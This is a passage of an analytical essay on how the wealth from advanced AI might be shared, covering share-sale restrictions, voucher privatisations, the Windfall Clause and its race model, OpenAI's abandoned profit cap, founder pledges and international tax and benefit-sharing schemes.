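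Growiec and colleagues state that people must not be able to transfer or accumulate individual holdings, since otherwise the holdings would no longer reduce inequality. They assert this in one sentence and don't derive it from their model. A sale at a fair price makes nobody poorer, because the seller's money is worth as much as the shares. Inequality returns if sellers spend the money, accept too little, or reinvest it at lower returns than the buyers earn. How quickly this would happen depends on how many people sell. If 5% of the remaining holders each year sold all their shares and spent the proceeds, 64% of recipients would have nothing left of their holdings after twenty years.

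### Coupons and supershares

In *Equal Shares*, Roemer (1996) worked through what a strict ban would require, using a plan for market socialism that he first published in 1994. People in his economy buy goods with ordinary money and company shares with coupons, and it is illegal to exchange coupons for money. On reaching adulthood, each citizen receives coupons worth an equal part of the country's productive property. The shares they buy bring dividends and votes for at least some of the directors. Owners can sell shares only for coupons and can't give them away, so the rich have no legal way to buy out the poor. When a citizen dies, their shares and coupons return to the state, which can then provide for the next generation.

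Because of the ban, companies can't raise money by selling shares, so they depend on state banks for credit. Hahnel explains in *A Future for Socialism* that the banks would also have to monitor managers. According to Bactra Review's *A Future for Socialism*, Roemer also restricts international capital flows, largely to stop citizens from indirectly turning coupons into cash.

One such route within the country would be for a company to sell its factories and pay out the proceeds as a dividend. This would suit elderly shareholders, because their shares expire when they die. Wonnell (1998), in *Roemer and Market Socialism*, argues more generally that the model would give companies, shareholders and officials perverse incentives.

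Growiec and colleagues describe a newer plan, Mark Garman's *Universal Basic Capital* (2025), that would leave most of the stock market alone. Large companies would have to transfer part of their market value to a public fund, which would issue equal "supershares" to everyone. Garman suggests basing each company's contribution on its domestic sales, so a company could not reduce what it owed by moving its headquarters abroad. To avoid contributing, it would have to give up its domestic customers. Belinfanti's *Citizen Capitalism* instead proposes a Universal Fund that is free to join and relies on voluntary gifts from companies and individuals. She accepts that the returns may be modest at first.

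### Russia's vouchers

Russia's mass privatisation gave people vouchers that they could freely sell. From October 1992 the government offered every citizen, including children, a voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles for a fee of 25 roubles, and nearly all of the country's 148 million people took one. Until mid-1994 they could exchange their vouchers for shares at auctions of state companies, hand them to an investment fund, or sell them for cash. Anatoly Chubais, the minister in charge, said a voucher would eventually be worth two Volga cars, but it usually sold for less than $20. Even at $20 each, all the vouchers together would have been worth only about $3 billion, although the programme privatised some 15,000 medium and large companies.

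The economists Maxim Boycko, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, who advised the government, defended free sale in *Privatizing Russia* (1995). Free sale gave poor households money at once and let investors assemble blocks of shares large enough to control managers.

In practice, managers and workers ended up with around two thirds of the average company. Most companies chose an option that let these insiders buy 51% of the votes at prices based on old book values, which inflation had made very low. Over time, managers bought out many of the workers. Hundreds of voucher funds collected perhaps a third of the vouchers, but many paid their members next to nothing, and some disappeared. By 2003, according to the economists Sergei Guriev and Andrei Rachinsky, 22 business groups controlled about 40% of the industry they surveyed.

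A lot went wrong besides letting people sell, so the outcome doesn't show that sales should have been banned. Consumer prices rose about 26-fold in 1992 and destroyed most people's savings, so many sold because they needed the money. Hardly anyone knew what the companies were worth. Courts did little to protect small shareholders, and managers could divert profits from people who had kept their shares. Many of the most famous fortunes also came more from the later "loans for shares" scheme of 1995 and 1996, in which well-connected banks acquired stakes in oil and metal companies as security for loans that the government never repaid.

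Czechoslovakia, by contrast, barred citizens from selling their vouchers, but this didn't protect them from intermediaries. Citizens could only bid their vouchers for shares or entrust them to a fund, and in the first round they placed more than 70% of their voucher points with investment funds. The best-known fund manager, Viktor Kožený, had promised a tenfold return, and investors in his funds later lost heavily as assets moved offshore.

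Russia is therefore good evidence that people in need sell cheaply when nobody can tell what their holdings are worth. It is weaker evidence about how people would treat shares in an index fund if the price were published and the courts worked. But a published price only tells people what their shares are worth. People without wages might be short of money all their lives, and so still feel pressure to sell.

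### Between free sale and a permanent ban

Sales can benefit both sides. Someone with two years to live and $200,000 in unsaleable shares that pay 2% a year would receive $8,000 from them before dying. Another person might want to sell shares to pay for an operation or a house. Many people would also say that a share they can never sell isn't really theirs. And if nobody can sell, no outsider can buy up a badly run company and replace its managers, which is why Roemer needed the banks.

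The ban on selling shares in Trump Accounts goes further than it needs to. Parents cannot refuse the donated SpaceX shares, and they cannot sell them for years, according to *Musk’s SpaceX gift puts Trump Accounts’ stock rules to the test* (Almazora, 2026). The investor Peter Diamandis (2026) reports in *You’re Going to Own a Piece of AI* that the ban lasts for five years or until the end of the year in which the child turns 17, whichever comes first. If SpaceX did badly, families would have to keep the shares as they lost value. Letting them swap the shares for an index fund would remove most of that risk without giving them any cash.

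| Rule | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Free sale | Nothing | People in need sell, perhaps cheaply, and ownership concentrates |
| Sale after a waiting period | Hasty sales before the assets have a reliable price | Ownership concentrates later |
| Sale of at most 5% of the remaining holding each year | Sudden loss of everything | A steady seller has 36% of the shares left after twenty years |
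| Exchange for other shares only | Cashing out | Disguised payouts, and no help in an emergency |
| No sale or exchange | Cashing out | People are stuck with failing companies |

Any limit on sales also needs a limit on borrowing. Otherwise, someone could take $100,000 from a lender today and sign over all future dividends, which is effectively a sale. Trammell and Ho point out that Americans already can't borrow against their future Social Security pensions. The simplest way to enforce such a rule is for courts to refuse to collect the debt, because few lenders would then make the loan.

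The best compromise is probably to lock a core of each person's capital that is large enough to live on, let people exchange the assets in it for others, and let them sell anything above it. This would meet the sufficiency standard and still leave people some choice. It would do less to prevent concentrated power, since a few buyers could end up owning everything outside the core. A cap on how much of a company any one buyer may own would address that more directly than restrictions on millions of small sellers.

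### Buying a share instead of receiving one

In Bostrom's Open Global Investment model, one or more companies develop AGI under government regulation, and anyone in the world may buy their shares. Foreign governments may invest too, perhaps up to 20% per country. The host government promises not to nationalise the companies or impose confiscatory taxes on them. Bostrom presents this as an improved version of what already exists, and sees its familiarity as an advantage. Property law is well established, and powerful people in many countries would have money at stake in upholding it. Rival states could also profit from AGI without racing to build their own.

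Bostrom argues that the model is fairer than a nationalised American project, which would exclude 95.8% of humanity. Even if all Americans had equal stakes in such a project, the worldwide Gini coefficient of ownership would be 0.96, compared with his estimate of 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership in general.

The comparison favors his model because Americans would receive their stakes in the national project free, while investors pay for theirs. A share's price already reflects the profits the market expects, so buyers earn unusually high returns only if the company exceeds those expectations. The gains made before those buyers invested went to founders and early investors.

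Votes could be more concentrated than profits. Bostrom illustrates this with three classes of shares, carrying 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each, and suggests that founders and other key parties might receive the 1,000-vote shares. If they held 1% of all shares, all in that class, and everyone else held one-vote shares, they would have 91% of the votes. He would prefer both votes and profits to be widely spread.

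Some critics especially object that the model would legitimise an immense windfall for people who, in their view, endangered everyone by building AGI companies. Defenders can reply that these people invested under the existing rules, and that governments could still tax very large gains at higher rates. This reasonably answers demands for confiscation, but promising investors that taxes won't be confiscatory would also make it harder to raise taxes later, when redistribution might matter most.

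Bostrom admits that people in poor countries would have very little influence, and asks what realistic alternative would give them more. He suggests that governments, charities and religious organisations could buy shares for those who can't afford any. Those people would in effect receive a capital grant, but only if someone with money chose to buy shares for them. Open investment does more to ease the fears of governments and wealthy investors who might otherwise fight over AGI than to help people who own nothing.

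## Company promises made before the profits arrive

Most of the taxes, funds and grants described so far need a government to act. A company can also promise to give away part of its profits before it knows whether there will be any. The most detailed plan of this kind is the Windfall Clause, which O'Keefe outlined in his 2019 talk. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) developed it into a binding contract between an AI company and whichever body would distribute the money.

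### What a company would owe

A shorter 2019 paper, *The Windfall Clause*, defined a windfall as profits that a company could not earn without transformative breakthroughs in AI. A court might struggle to decide what caused a company's profits, and the 2020 report uses their size instead. It suggests that a windfall begins when a company's yearly profits before tax reach about 1% of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. That is now more than $1 trillion, a yearly profit no company has ever earned.

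The rates work like income tax brackets. O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when they expect gross world product to be $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars).

| Profits as a share of gross world product | Rate | Profits in this bracket | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2,412 billion | $24 billion |
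| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | $0 | $0 |

The company would owe $488 billion, just under 10% of its profits. O'Keefe and colleagues present these rates only as an illustration. The 1% rate is close to what large American companies already give to charity. It is partly meant to get companies making small payments early, which would test the system and make it harder for them to deny later that the contract binds them.

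The payment rises steeply with a company's profits. A company whose profits equaled half of gross world product would owe about 22% of gross world product. Fifty companies with profits of 1% each would make the same total profit but owe less than 0.5% between them. The clause therefore guards against a single dominant company much better than against a high share of income going to capital in general.

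O'Keefe and colleagues outline three bodies that could distribute the money. A Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund would have experts in fields such as public health and economics make grants wherever they expected the most benefit per dollar. A Windfall Trust would hold the money for all living people equally. An AI for Good Fund would pay teams to use AI for widely agreed aims, such as the United Nations' development goals. Shared equally among ten billion people, the $488 billion would come to $49 each per year. If all of it went to the poorest billion, they would each get $488 per year.

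### Why a company might sign early

A promise to share windfall profits costs a company little while those profits are unlikely and far away. O'Keefe and colleagues suppose that in 2019 a company had a 1% chance of owing $488 billion every year from 2060 onwards. Discounting future costs by 10% a year, they estimate that the commitment would cost the company about $650 million. Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave nearly two thirds of that amount that year. A company that signed would benefit immediately, through goodwill, easier recruitment and perhaps a lower risk of hostile regulation.

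The cost grows quickly as a windfall becomes more likely and closer. If the company had a 50% chance of owing the same amount every year, starting in five years, the same method would put the cost at about $1.4 trillion, over 2,000 times as much. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that signing would therefore be evidence that a company does not expect a windfall soon.

Their legal argument also relies on the low expected cost. Directors must act in their company's interests, so they need a legal justification for giving away hundreds of billions of dollars. Courts in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, generally allow donations that could benefit the company, as long as the amount is reasonable. To judge what is reasonable, courts have used the limit on tax deductions for corporate gifts, 10% of taxable income, as a guide.

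A payment under the clause could exceed that limit, but O'Keefe and colleagues argue that courts should judge the promise by its expected cost at the time of signing. They compare the promise to stock options. Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg options in 2005, when investors valued the company at $100 million. He later made over $5.3 billion from them, but that does not make the original grant unreasonable. O'Keefe and colleagues add that shareholders would probably have only three years after signing to sue. However, no court has ruled on a Windfall Clause, and the argument would be much weaker if a company signed when a windfall was imminent.

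### A clause in a race to build AI

O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the clause mainly to share wealth, but it might also make AI development safer. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a clause to a model of an AI race that Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016. Each company has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a company down, so the one with the highest c − s wins. The winner's s is the probability of avoiding a disaster that would leave every company with nothing. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e, where e, called enmity, is 0 if companies don't mind losing and 1 if losing is as bad as a disaster.

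Suppose that the companies know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and e is 0.5. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the runner-up could win by lowering its own to just under 0.3. Its expected payoff would then be almost 0.3, compared with 0.25 if it let the leader win. The leader therefore has to lower its safety level to 0.4, which is its lead divided by e. The runner-up then no longer gains by lowering its safety level further to win, but the probability of disaster is 60%.

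A clause makes losing less bad, because the winner gives part of the prize to causes the losers also value. The table continues the example, on the assumption that every company values a donated dollar as much as 60 cents of its own profit.

| Share of the prize pledged | Probability of avoiding disaster | Leader's expected payoff | Runner-up's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
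| 50% | 64% | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| 71% | 100% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| 100% | 100% | 0.60 | 0.60 |

A 71% pledge is best for the leader, which gives up most of the prize but no longer has to risk a disaster to win.

Bova and colleagues also ask whether companies would pledge the whole prize before they knew who was ahead. In their standard example, with two companies, the average risk of disaster without a clause is 23%, and both companies would sign if they valued a donated dollar at least 58% as much as a dollar of profit. With five companies, the risk is 45% and the threshold falls to 33%. Companies sign more readily in a more dangerous race because they can expect to gain less from racing without a clause.

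The results depend on companies believing that the winner will pay. If they put the chance of this at only 50%, the 71% pledge would have the same effect as a pledge of about 36%, and the probability of avoiding disaster would be 53%. In the model, the clause also takes effect only if every competitor signs.

Bova and colleagues are too optimistic about races with a clear leader when they conclude that companies would rarely want to back out once they learned who was ahead. A company whose lead is at least e can be completely safe and still win, so the clause only costs it money. By the model's formulas, this happens in 56% of races in the two-company example and in 24% with five companies.

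The pledges that substantially reduce the risk of disaster in the model are also much larger than those in O'Keefe and colleagues' schedule. A pledge of 10%, roughly what their $5 trillion company would owe, would raise the probability of avoiding disaster in the table only from 40% to 43%. The model assumes a single winner, a disaster that hurts all companies equally, and safety measures that always slow development. It is a good argument that sharing could reduce the pressure to cut corners, but weak evidence about how much real companies would pledge.

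### What happened to OpenAI's profit cap

No AI company appears to have signed a Windfall Clause, although OpenAI helped to fund the 2020 report. OpenAI (2019) had already announced a similar promise, limiting what investors and employees could earn from the company and assigning everything above the limit to the nonprofit that controlled it. The first investors could earn up to 100 times their investment. In an example from TechCrunch, someone who put in $10 million would reach the cap at $1 billion.

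OpenAI's promise to cap investors' profits left it room to change the terms. It negotiated later caps with each investor, and warned in its announcement that it might "update our implementation as the world changes". According to *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, Altman said in 2021 that the caps had fallen to single digits, but the press reported in 2023 that they would rise by 20% a year from 2025, which would double them about every four years.

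In May 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that it would replace the capped structure with ordinary shares. Altman told employees that the caps had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not now that there were many strong competitors. OpenAI also faced pressure from investors. Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* cites reports that recent investors could demand tens of billions of dollars back if the company did not remove its nonprofit controls by certain deadlines.

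OpenAI completed the change in October 2025, after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, either of whom could have blocked it. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held 47%. The foundation still appoints the company's directors, and it will receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

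The OpenAI Foundation had holdings worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, making it the largest American charity by assets, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). That figure includes $26.8 billion in rights to OpenAI shares, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) also reports.

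Whether the nonprofit gained or lost depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Suppose the old caps had limited investors and employees to $1 trillion in total. If OpenAI paid its owners $500 billion, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the caps, but it would get $130 billion from a 26% stake. If OpenAI paid out $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $9 trillion under the caps, but it would get $2.6 trillion from the stake, plus whatever the extra shares earned.

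The new terms are therefore better for the nonprofit if OpenAI does moderately well, and probably much worse if it earns the kind of windfall the caps were meant for. Critics object mainly to the second possibility. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, argues that most of the money OpenAI might ever make would come from profits above $1 trillion. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes Altman's 2020 remark that AGI might capture all the future value in the reachable universe, and that it was "for sure not okay for one group of investors to have" that value.

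But if the caps really were going to rise by 20% a year, a $1 trillion limit in 2025 would have passed $10 trillion by 2038. The nonprofit would then have received nothing from a $10 trillion payout. The promise may have lost much of its value before OpenAI abandoned it.

### What founders have pledged

Several founders of AI companies have promised to give away their own wealth. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that all of the company's co-founders had pledged 80% of their wealth. He also wrote that employees had pledged shares worth billions of dollars, which Anthropic had committed to matching. Mark Zuckerberg signed the Giving Pledge in 2010, xAI founder Elon Musk in 2012 and Altman in 2024. In 2015, Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, also promised to give away 99% of their Facebook shares during their lives.

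The Giving Pledge, a public promise by billionaires to donate more than half of their wealth, has no legal force. The Institute for Policy Studies, a left-wing American think tank, found in 2025 that only 8 of the 22 American signatories who had died had given away that much. Amodei did not describe any legal terms for the co-founders' 80% pledge, so it is unclear whether anyone could enforce it. Entrepreneurs who join Founders Pledge, a separate organisation, do make a legally binding commitment to donate a percentage of what they earn when they sell their shares.

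A founder's pledge also covers only that founder's wealth. If the founders together own 10% of a company and each pledges 80% of their stake, they give away 8% of the company, and the pledge doesn't cover the other shareholders' 90%. That 8% is still close to the share of profits that O'Keefe and colleagues' $5 trillion company would owe, and the founders would give at any level of profit.

### How a promise could fail

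A company might try to avoid paying by moving its profits to a subsidiary that had not signed the agreement. O'Keefe and colleagues would prevent this by binding the parent company and counting the profits of the whole group. The company also could not legally pay the money to shareholders first, because dividends may come only from what remains after its debts. It could still keep its profits low by spending unnecessarily. Basing the payment on the company's market value would make this harder, but the company might then owe money in a year when it earned nothing.

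A company also could not avoid the clause by selling the AI to a company that had not signed, they argue, because the sale price would count as profit. This is convincing once the AI is earning a windfall, but less so before then. Suppose an AI system has a 10% chance of earning $5 trillion in 2060 and otherwise earns nothing. If its owner sold it in advance for $500 billion, the owner would owe about $2 billion under the clause. Keeping it would mean a 10% chance of owing $488 billion, or about $49 billion on average. The clause could close this gap by requiring any buyer to sign too.

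The parties might also rewrite the terms, as happened with OpenAI's cap. The intended beneficiaries had no vote, and only public officials could object on their behalf. Under a Windfall Clause, the body that distributes the money would be a party to the contract, so the company could not change it alone. This protects the public only if that body is independent. When OpenAI restructured, all but one of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also joined the company's board. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest a remedy from the legal scholar Geoffrey Manne, in which a charity gives an outside party a contractual right to monitor its managers and sue them if they neglect its purpose.

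A company that earned a windfall would be among the most powerful organisations in the world, and it might bribe or threaten judges or outmatch its opponents in court. O'Keefe and colleagues propose choosing courts with wide reach and a good record of enforcement, and making the company pay the other side's legal fees. They would also consider giving the body that distributes the windfall shares in the company and access to any AI that would give the company an advantage in a lawsuit. They concede that no contract can guarantee the rule of law. The provision for AI access has the same weakness, because a company willing to defy a court could refuse to hand over its AI.

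Even a company that pays everything it promised may have too much say over who benefits. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) announced that the OpenAI Foundation had chosen to devote its first $25 billion to health and to protecting society against the risks of AI. The public did not make those choices, even if they are good ones. Orson Aguilar, a leader of a coalition that monitors OpenAI, has asked whether the foundation is "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk" (Chronicle of Philanthropy).

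O'Keefe and colleagues suggest letting people elect some of those who distribute the money and giving individuals the right to challenge their decisions in court. Managers could come from several countries and be barred from approving grants that mainly benefit their own country. But they also suggest giving companies some influence over the spending, to make them more willing to sign. In Bova and colleagues' model, companies accept a large pledge only if they value what the money will pay for. Companies may therefore be least willing to accept the rules that best protect the public from donors' preferences.

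## Sharing between countries

National taxes, funds and capital grants usually share wealth only within a country. Even if the United States divided all its capital income equally among Americans, the 96% of humanity who live elsewhere would receive nothing. The gap between countries could then widen quickly. After ten years, an economy that doubled every year, the limit in the *AI 2040* scenario, would be 1,024 times as large, while one that grew by 3% a year would be 1.3 times as large.

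People in poor countries now share in rich countries' growth mainly by making goods for export or by emigrating to work and sending money home. The World Bank estimates that migrants sent about $685 billion to low- and middle-income countries in 2024, more than three times what rich governments gave in aid. In *The Missing Institution*, an essay for the Windfall Trust, Yelizarova warns that machines could undercut even the lowest wages, so companies might move production back to rich countries. A country that lost both exports and remittances would have little left to tax when its people most needed help.

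### Where the machines are and who owns them

Almost three quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Europe hosts about 5% of AI computing capacity. The leading AI developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are American, and their closest rivals are mostly Chinese. America's lead may shrink, because power supplies, permits and local opposition limit how fast companies can build data centres there. But most countries would gain little if companies built them in China or the Gulf instead.

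Income follows ownership, which can differ from location. Growiec and colleagues allow for this in their model. If capital K earns a return r, foreigners own a fraction ζ of it, and the tax rate is τ, a country's residents receive this much from capital after tax:

(1 − τ)(1 − ζ)rK

Suppose, with invented figures, that a country produces $10,000 per person a year, that 80% of this is capital income, and that foreigners own 90% of the capital. Then $7,200 per person goes abroad. A 30% tax on the capital income that residents keep would fund a payment of $240 per person, compared with $2,400 if residents owned all the capital.

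Growiec and colleagues point out that inequality inside the country might even fall, because the richest owners would live elsewhere. A government that looked only at its own Gini coefficient could mistake that fall for success.

A government can also tax the profits that foreigners earn from machines on its territory. But when its residents buy AI services from a data centre abroad, there may be hardly any local profit to tax. The model also leaves out countries such as Norway that own capital abroad and so receive profits from other countries.

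Poor countries could also lose investment. In *Simulating the Global Effect of Transformative AI*, Benzell and Ye (2024) model 17 regions in which automation proceeds ten times as fast as usual. Compared with automation at the usual pace, this raises American GDP in 2050 by more than 70% but hardly changes world GDP. In the model, countries with expensive labour adopt the new technology first, and their demand for investment pushes up interest rates everywhere. Countries with cheap labour then struggle to attract capital.

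The simulation stops well short of full automation, with capital's share of American income reaching 60% by 2060. In it, China does not adopt the most advanced technology until 2046, which is hard to believe because China already leads the United States in making industrial robots. The mechanism is more convincing for poorer countries that have neither robots nor the money to buy them.

### Money, access and shares

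GovAI's *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* distinguishes three ways to share AI's benefits across borders. Countries could receive access to AI systems, part of the financial proceeds, or resources such as compute. They could also buy shares in AI companies.

Transfers between governments are the simplest way to share the proceeds. *An International Plan for Sustainable Development* proposes a union of willing countries that would introduce new taxes, including on wealth and corporate income. Each country would keep most of the revenue and pay 1% of its national income into a common pool. If every country joined today, the pool would receive about $1.2 trillion a year, or roughly $140 per person worldwide. If the money went only to the poorest billion people, each would get $1,200. Without the United States, the pool would be about a quarter smaller, and the loss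 would grow if AI income concentrated there.

Yelizarova would instead pay individuals directly from a global fund, starting with the poorest communities. The fund might own shares in AI companies, collect a charge from large employers that automate many jobs, or receive part of national taxes on capital. She also suggests a trade in which AI companies get broad exemptions from copyright law and the public gets an income. But national governments grant copyright exemptions, so American legislators would have to bargain on behalf of foreigners, who can't vote for them.

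A global fund would also need someone to enforce people's claims to payments. Yelizarova contrasts Alaska, where the state can cut the dividend, with the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, whose tribal law protects payments of $3,000 to $6,000 twice a year from casino revenue. The tribe's government can enforce that law, but nobody has comparable authority over all the countries that would pay into a global fund.

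Access to AI may be cheaper for the leading countries to provide, but they could withdraw it. The Oxford Martin School's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* describes other countries as therefore facing a choice between dependency and weakness. They can rely on American or Chinese systems and risk restrictions and unfavourable terms, or avoid those systems and fall behind.

A host government could tax a local data centre and, in a serious dispute, seize it. But the equipment would lose value quickly. If chips lost 30% of their value a year, as in Albrecht's example, they would be worth a sixth as much after five years, and the government would need a foreign supplier to replace them.

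Someone has to pay for a country's shares, and poor countries can save little. In a country with an average income of $1,000, saving 5% would provide $50 per person each year. If the investments grew by 18% a year, the fund would hold about $7,300 per person after twenty years, enough to pay each person $290 a year at 4%. That would help someone so poor a great deal, but Norway's fund already holds more than 50 times as much per citizen as this fund would. A host country can also freeze foreign holdings if relations break down. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves.

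### What other countries could bargain with

Plan A, the recommendation in *AI 2040*, combines several of these benefits. Once the United States and China agree to pace AI development, other countries accept the same rules. In return, they get data centres on their territory, access to the AI systems and a share of the future wealth. People outside the United States receive a smaller dividend than Americans do. Astral Codex Ten calls the other countries "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers" and says including them "isn't strictly necessary", because none of them could do much with AI alone.

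If that is right, the other countries' share is a gift that the two powers could reduce whenever they liked. Its value depends on what those countries could withhold.

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* notes that essential parts of the chip supply chain are in Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan. Chip factories and the machines inside them take a long time to build, so these countries could withhold supplies that others couldn't quickly replace. This would give them considerable bargaining power early in a rapid AI takeoff. Forethought suggests that America's democratic allies strengthen their position by building more data centres and more advanced chip factories.

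Astral Codex Ten is more skeptical and calls the countries outside the United States and China that design or make AI chips "client states kept on very short leashes". Taiwan could hardly refuse to supply the country it relies on for protection against China. The advantage would also disappear once the leading powers could make every component themselves. And the four countries contain less than 3% of the world's population, so they could negotiate well for their own citizens without helping anyone else.

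Most other countries have less to offer, though some have minerals, cheap electricity or many customers. Their cooperation with inspectors might be worth paying for because, according to the plan, 98.5% of existing chips would be located but the missing 1.5% would be a serious danger. A country that refused inspections could shelter a secret project. Instead of paying such a country, the leading powers could cut off its chip supply, which would probably cost less.

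Rivalry between the United States and China helps smaller countries too. GovAI's reasons why the United States might share AI include winning markets from China and persuading other countries to adopt common safety rules. Plan A might weaken the first motive, since two cooperating powers have less need to compete for allies. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that middle powers can't individually match the United States or China but could preserve some independence by working together. A coalition would do more for the poorest countries if its chipmaking members refused to settle until everyone had a share, but they would have little selfish reason to do that.

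The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disagreements. Under the plan, a majority of nations "weighted by bargaining clout" would decide what happens to a risky training method. The essay's author doubts that democracies other than the United States would have much say, because China would object to being outvoted. One of the plan's authors replied that even a loose arrangement would improve on the present situation, and offered to adopt a better one if somebody proposed it.

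That may be a reasonable answer on safety, where the United States and China both have something to lose. It is less reassuring about money, because the countries that most need a share have the least influence. A treaty could promise them a fixed percentage of the revenue from compute permits, so they would not have to bargain for it every year, but they would still need a way to make the United States and China pay.

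### Capital flight and the global minimum tax

Companies can leave a country that taxes capital to benefit its own citizens. Benzell and Ye simulate an American basic income of $5,000 a year. If the United States alone raised its corporate tax to fund it, businesses would leave and every group would be worse off. Funding the same payment with a progressive income tax or a value-added tax would help the poorest three quarters of Americans and lower GDP by only 2–3% by 2050.

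Those taxes work better in the simulation because people are harder to move than profits. A consumption tax can also cover AI services from abroad, but local customers would probably bear most of it through higher prices, leaving the foreign owners' profits largely intact.

If enough countries agreed on a minimum tax rate, companies would have less reason to move. The most ambitious attempt so far is the 15% global minimum tax. More than 130 countries agreed on its outline in 2021, and it applies to multinational groups with yearly revenue of at least €750 million.

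Suppose such a group earns $1 billion in a country that taxes it at 5%. It owes a further 10%, or $100 million. The country where it earned the money can collect this through a domestic top-up tax. If that country doesn't, the parent company's home country can collect it under the income inclusion rule. If neither does, Bloomberg Government's *Countries Carve Out US Business From Global Minimum Tax* explains that the undertaxed profits rule lets other countries where the group operates collect it. So tax havens gain little by undercutting other countries, and a large country can't protect its companies simply by staying out.

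The United States stayed out and objected to other countries taxing its companies in this way. In 2025 Congress considered higher taxes on investors from countries that did so, but dropped the idea when the G7 group of rich democracies agreed in June to exempt American companies. In January 2026 the wider group of about 147 countries and jurisdictions accepted guidance implementing the G7 agreement, on the grounds that American law already taxes these companies' profits sufficiently (Mayer Brown, 2026). Corporate groups with American parent companies are exempt from both the income inclusion rule and the undertaxed profits rule for fiscal years beginning on or after 1 January 2026, according to EY's *OECD releases 'side-by-side' arrangement exempting US multinationals* (2026).

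The law firm Weil points out that the exemption does not cover domestic top-up taxes. In the example, the country where an American group earned its $1 billion could still collect the $100 million. But if it chose not to, no other country could use the two rules to collect it. The United States has its own tax on foreign profits, but that tax pools profits from different countries, so high taxes in one can make up for low taxes in another.

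In *The OECD's “Side-by-Side” System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax*, Milin and Georges consider the side-by-side system flawed but better than abandoning the tax. Harsher critics cited by Regfollower say it locks in billions in lost revenue and that momentum for reform is moving to the United Nations. The United States walked out of the UN's tax negotiations in February 2025.

This is a discouraging precedent for a global tax on AI wealth. The system survived only by exempting companies based in the United States, where most of the leading AI developers are. It was also never designed to fund anything like a global basic income. Before the exemption, the OECD, the group of mostly rich countries that hosts the talks, estimated that the tax would raise $155–192 billion a year, or about $20 per person worldwide. That revenue goes to the governments that collect the tax rather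 than to the people who need it most.

Countries that act alone face similar pressure. Canada planned a tax on large digital companies' revenue from Canadian users, but abandoned it in June 2025 after Trump broke off trade talks. A small country that tried to tax foreign AI companies would be even less able to resist such pressure.

### Would private giving be enough?

Some people hope that extreme wealth will make this bargaining unnecessary, because giving away even a small fraction of it would help others a great deal. L Rudolf L calculates that if American billionaires spent 1% of their wealth on people abroad, their total wealth would have to double about 16 times for that 1% to provide $500,000 to everyone on Earth.

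The arithmetic is right. The table assumes that the billionaires' wealth grows by 18% a year, as in earlier examples, and that they make a single gift of 1%. Gifts to 8.2 billion people would total $4.1 quadrillion, so the billionaires would need $410 quadrillion. Sixteen doublings multiply wealth 65,536-fold, which implies a starting fortune of about $6.3 trillion, close to what American billionaires owned when the essay appeared in late 2024. If they now own 50% more, the number of doublings needed falls by less than one.

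| Doublings | Years at 18% growth | Gift per person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $8 |
| 6 | 25 | $490 |
| 10 | 42 | $7,800 |
| 16 | 67 | $500,000 |

Most people alive today would be old or dead by the time of the $500,000 gift. If wealth doubled every few months, as L Rudolf L imagines, the wait would be only a few years. The doublings would also have to increase what money can buy for human needs, so higher share prices alone would not count. The billionaires would keep the other 99% and nearly all the power that comes with it.

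The calculation works even if only 1% of billionaires give, provided they hold 1% of the wealth and give all of it. Bill Gates has promised that his foundation will spend about $200 billion by 2045, much of it on health in poor countries. The $200 billion is around 3% of the $6.3 trillion, so L Rudolf L's figure of 1% is plausible for today's billionaires.

It is less clear whether this would stay plausible for decades, because donors' fortunes grow more slowly than those of people who give nothing. Someone who gave away 1% of their wealth every year would have about half as much after 67 years as an equally successful investor who kept everything. The largest fortunes would increasingly belong to people who preferred not to give, or to heirs with other interests.

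Countries don't necessarily give away a larger share of their income as they grow richer. Rich governments gave about 0.5% of national income as foreign aid in the early 1960s and 0.33% in 2024, less than half the 0.7% target that the United Nations adopted in 1970. American income per person more than tripled over the same period. Aid then fell sharply in 2025, when the United States closed its main aid agency, USAID. Governments have also given aid to win allies and open markets, and those motives would weaken if poor countries no longer had anything the donors needed.

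## Dividing resources in space

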